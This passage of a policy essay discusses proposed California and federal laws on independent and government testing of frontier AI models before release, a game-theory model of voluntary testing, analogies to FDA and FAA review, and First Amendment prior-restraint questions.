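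In September 2026, without waiting for those figures, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which led to recommendations in November. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately in an emergency.

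These recommendations would fill the largest gap in SB 53, though independent organisations rather than state officials would do the testing. The usual problems of audits would remain, including who pays the auditors and how much access they get. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about these problems.

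Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced several bills before then, on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of them closely and endorses both. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and could cap how fast models improve. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading developers.

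### The federal bills

On 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department.

House members have preferred audits. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, describes the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the dangers of frontier models and of unchecked presidential control over them.

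In September, senators from both parties were working on another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

The proposals differ on each of the five questions that any review has to answer:

1. **Who is covered?** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Either approach would be easier for a company to check than the National Security Agency's classified threshold.
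2. **When does access start?** Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer would have to take part before deploying its system. The Great American AI Act draft instead requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A model released a week after one audit could be on sale for nearly six months before the next.
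3. **What do testers get?** The Energy Department could ask for a system's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. That would be much deeper access than developers usually give outside evaluators.
4. **Who sees the results?** AGORA's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes both standardised and classified tests, so the public might see only some of the findings. The FRONTIER Act relies more on documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its tests.
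5. **What can follow from a bad result?** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and bars them from deploying the system. But its ban seems to depend on whether a company takes part, not on whether its model passes. The Senate draft of September 2026 deals with that problem more directly, because it would let the government block an unsafe model.

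None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes both senators pressing for a vote on their AI legislation in September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

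The November elections improved the prospects for a stronger law by giving Democrats control of both houses from January. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had proposed a federal testing role in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She would be in line to lead the committee, which handled the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. President Trump, who favours self-regulation, could still veto a bill.

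State laws may be the hardest issue to compromise on. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In a coalition letter, ARI (2026) and groups such as Consumer Reports ask Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. Developers would prefer one set of rules, but a weak federal law that replaced state laws could leave the country with fewer safeguards than it has now.

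### A game with two companies

Voluntary testing can fail even when every company would be better off if all of them took part. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models ready for release. Each must decide whether to submit its model for a month of government testing.

The payoffs below are invented and are in units of $100 million. Each company earns 10 if both launch at the same time. If one launches a month before the other, it takes 4 from its rival. A company that submits to testing gains 2, because the testers find flaws that would have cost it money later. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

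| | Birch submits | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder submits | 12, 12 | 8, 14 |
| Alder skips | 14, 8 | 10, 10 |

If Birch submits, Alder earns 12 by submitting and 14 by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder earns 8 by submitting and 10 by skipping. Alder therefore earns 2 more by skipping whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same choice. They both skip and earn 10 each, though they would have earned 12 each by submitting together.

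Let *s* be the business a company loses by launching later, *b* the value of the tests to the company, and *r* any other reward for submitting. Submitting pays when:

*b* + *r* > *s*

Here *b* is 2 and *s* is 4, so *r* has to be more than 2. It could come from several places:

- **Procurement.** The government could buy only from companies that submit their models. If those contracts were worth 3, both companies would submit.
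- **Liability.** Skipping the tests might make a company 5 percentage points more likely to lose a lawsuit costing 60. That is an expected cost of 3, which is also enough.
- **Reputation.** Customers might pay more for a tested model, or a refusal might make a strict law more likely.

The companies can also keep each other submitting models for testing if they face this choice with every new model. Suppose each will submit until the other skips, and will then never submit again. A company that skips gains 2 now but loses 2 at every later launch, so both will keep submitting if they value each launch more than 50% as much as the one before it. But if a month's lead is worth 10 instead of 4, skipping gains the company 8 now, and the threshold rises to 80%. Voluntary testing is therefore most likely to break down when companies think that one launch could decide who wins the race.

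Rewards also differ between companies. Suppose Alder sells to the government and gets an extra 3 for submitting, while Birch does neither.ألder submits and Birch skips. Alder earns 11 and Birch 14, and neither can do better by switching its choice alone. This resembles the situation in May 2026, when five leading American developers had testing agreements with CAISI and Meta did not, though Meta may have had other reasons.

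In this game, a fine would change a company's decision only if the company expected to lose more than 2, or $200 million, by skipping. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make no difference. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would total only $30 million after a month, so its ban on deployment would matter much more.

The payoffs also leave out the effects on everyone else. If testing Heron would save hospitals $1 billion, neither company counts that saving when it decides. This is a standard reason for regulation, and it applies even if both companies act sensibly.

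### The case for a duty

A legal duty would require both Alder and Birch to submit their models. Every company above the threshold would face the same delay, so a cautious company would no longer lose business to a careless one. The ARI letter argues that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is a fair description of the law, although companies have sometimes given testers substantial access.

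Published criteria would help developers as well as the public. Before training a model, Alder could find out whether the law covered it, how long testing would take and which results would cause problems, and then set a realistic launch date. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had no such criteria to plan around.

A statute could also let a company challenge a decision in court. Conner argues that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, but with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The courts would have to rule quickly. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days, which is little time for an ordinary lawsuit but long enough to lose customers. A law could make a restriction expire after, say, ten days unless a judge extends it.

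These protections would make favouritism harder. If officials cleared Birch's model and held back Alder's, Alder could compare the test results with the published thresholds and challenge the unequal treatment in court. Critics of the current system, who call it de facto licensing, worry about this kind of treatment.

A badly written statute could keep many of the current faults. If Congress required companies to submit models but left the tests and thresholds classified, the law would cover them equally, but they still couldn't tell what they had to pass. The Congressional Research Service asks Congress more neutrally whether the voluntary approach is enough or whether safety concerns justify federal requirements for testing before release.

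### The case against

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that review before release would become a bottleneck and invite political capture, in which a regulator serves politicians or a favoured company instead of the public. He points to China, where a light filing requirement came to work like a licence. He would keep CAISI's voluntary testing, which needs no new law.

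His main worry is that review would give the government leverage over companies. An administration might first ask a company to show that its model won't help build a cyber weapon. A later one could ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy. The company would have a strong reason to give in, because its revenue would depend on officials' approval.

This is a serious objection to giving officials a broad power to approve models, but a weaker defence of the voluntary system. Five weeks after Loesel wrote in May 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market without a licensing law. Officials already had leverage, and no statute limited their reasons for using it. Congress could restrict reviewers to listed dangers and forbid them to consider a model's political answers. A future administration might still look for ways around those limits, but a company could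 cite the law in court.

Even a fair review could cause long delays if the government had too few testers. Companies have recently released as many as six models in three months. If each model needed a full team for four weeks, testing six would take 24 team-weeks, but one team has only 13 weeks in a three-month period. The government would need at least two teams with the right expertise, and more if several launches came at once. If a law forbade release until testing was finished, any shortage of staff would hold up developers' releases. A fixed deadline would avoid that, but a rushed team might miss something.

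A duty could also favour large companies. OpenAI or Google can assign lawyers and engineers to a review, while a small developer may have to take staff away from building its product. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue exempt most small companies, but California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Developers of open-weight models can't do this for copies on other people's computers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

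A duty to give early access would be easier for these developers to meet than for closed developers, because they plan to publish their weights anyway and so risk less by handing them over. The delay before release might still hurt them.

A legal duty in the United States could also make companies less candid with testers, as one in Britain might. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees responsible for handling safety risks who report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Their reports could help officials learn about concealment, but would not restore informal cooperation.

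### Delay and capture in medicine and aviation

American drug regulation supports the worry about delay. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of about 27 months to approve a standard new drug in 1993 and about 14 months in 2001. Between those years, drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines.

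More staff and fixed deadlines can therefore greatly shorten a queue. But even 14 months is far too long for an AI model, which its developer may replace within a few months. American reviews of AI models need not take that long, because tests on a model produce results much faster than tests on patients. The order of June 2026 allows 30 days.

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues studied whether FDA review deadlines affected drug safety. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the data. The study still suggests that a deadline can push reviewers to approve a product before they have finished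 checking it. An AI law could reduce that pressure by allowing one short extension, with written reasons.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of the worry about regulatory capture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said its approval took five years and 110,000 hours of staff work, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the checking. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down.

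A House committee concluded in 2020 that conflicts of interest in this arrangement had endangered passengers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

A slow approval process can therefore still miss a fatal flaw if the regulator depends on the company's own staff. The same could happen in AI if officials relied on company tests, or on auditors who need the company to hire them again. But ending aircraft approval would have left Boeing with even less outside scrutiny. The FAA needed enough of its own experts to check the most dangerous parts, and AI regulators would too.

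### Prior restraint

A law requiring approval before release could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something until an official allows it. If publishing a model is speech, requiring approval first might be a prior restraint.

The best-known case about software concerned Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish in the 1990s, when he was a graduate student. Export rules required him to get a licence. A federal district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech, and a panel of appeals court judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case, which left the opinion with no binding force, and the government relaxed its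 rules.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from case law that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers learn ideas from one another's source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mainly tell a computer what to do. They think the amendment also protects text that people write with a model's help. An opponent of licensing could use that point, because blocking a model stops people from writing with it. Courts have not settled either question.

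Licensing AI models could be lawful even if courts treated the models as speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing secret research, from an administrative one, such as a permit system. Courts allow the classic kind only when publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They can accept a permit system with proper safeguards, and Mark and Scher expect approval of AI models to count as an administrative restraint. The paper's optimism about regulation is unsurprising, since Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but the paper also identifies serious legal obstacles.

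The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period, and could keep a film off the screen only by going to court and proving that it was unprotected. The court had to rule promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the justices rejected a rule that let a mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks without clear standards.

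If courts applied these cases to AI, they would be more likely to uphold a detailed statute than an official's unexplained decision. Suppose a law gave officials 30 days to test Heron against a published description of dangerous hacking abilities, and required them to persuade a judge before blocking it for longer. That would resemble the system described in *Freedman*. A law that let officials reject Heron as "contrary to the public interest" would be much easier to challenge, and a law that let them judge the model's political opinions would be even easier to challenge.

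Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to create such a system. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. A court might therefore strike down a licensing system based on an old statute without ruling on free speech. Even with a new statute, ordinary rule-making could be too slow for AI, so Congress might need to write the main procedures into the law.

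A duty to give testers access raises a different constitutional question, because it does not stop anyone from publishing. Heron's developer could hand over a copy on 1 February and still release the model on 1 March, whatever the testers found. A challenge would more likely concern privacy, trade secrets or compelled speech.

The Supreme Court has ruled on similar demands. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before obeying it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, it held that trade secrets can be property. The government can require companies to submit such data, but may owe them compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to keep. An AI access law would be less open to legal challenge if it let companies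 quickly contest excessive requests and required testers to keep the model secure.

Reporting duties carry some legal risk too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation. SB 53's reports on catastrophic risk are more factual, which should make them easier to defend, but a company could argue that its opinion of a risk is also speech.

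A law that requires only access to a model can still hold up its release, as an approval requirement would. If a law forbids release until 30 days after the developer submits the model, it restrains publication for those 30 days, even if officials cannot reject the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment would also block a company that refused to hand over its model. To avoid the prior-restraint problem as far as possible, Congress could punish refusal with a large fine instead of delaying or blocking release, but a company might then pay the fine and release the model untested.
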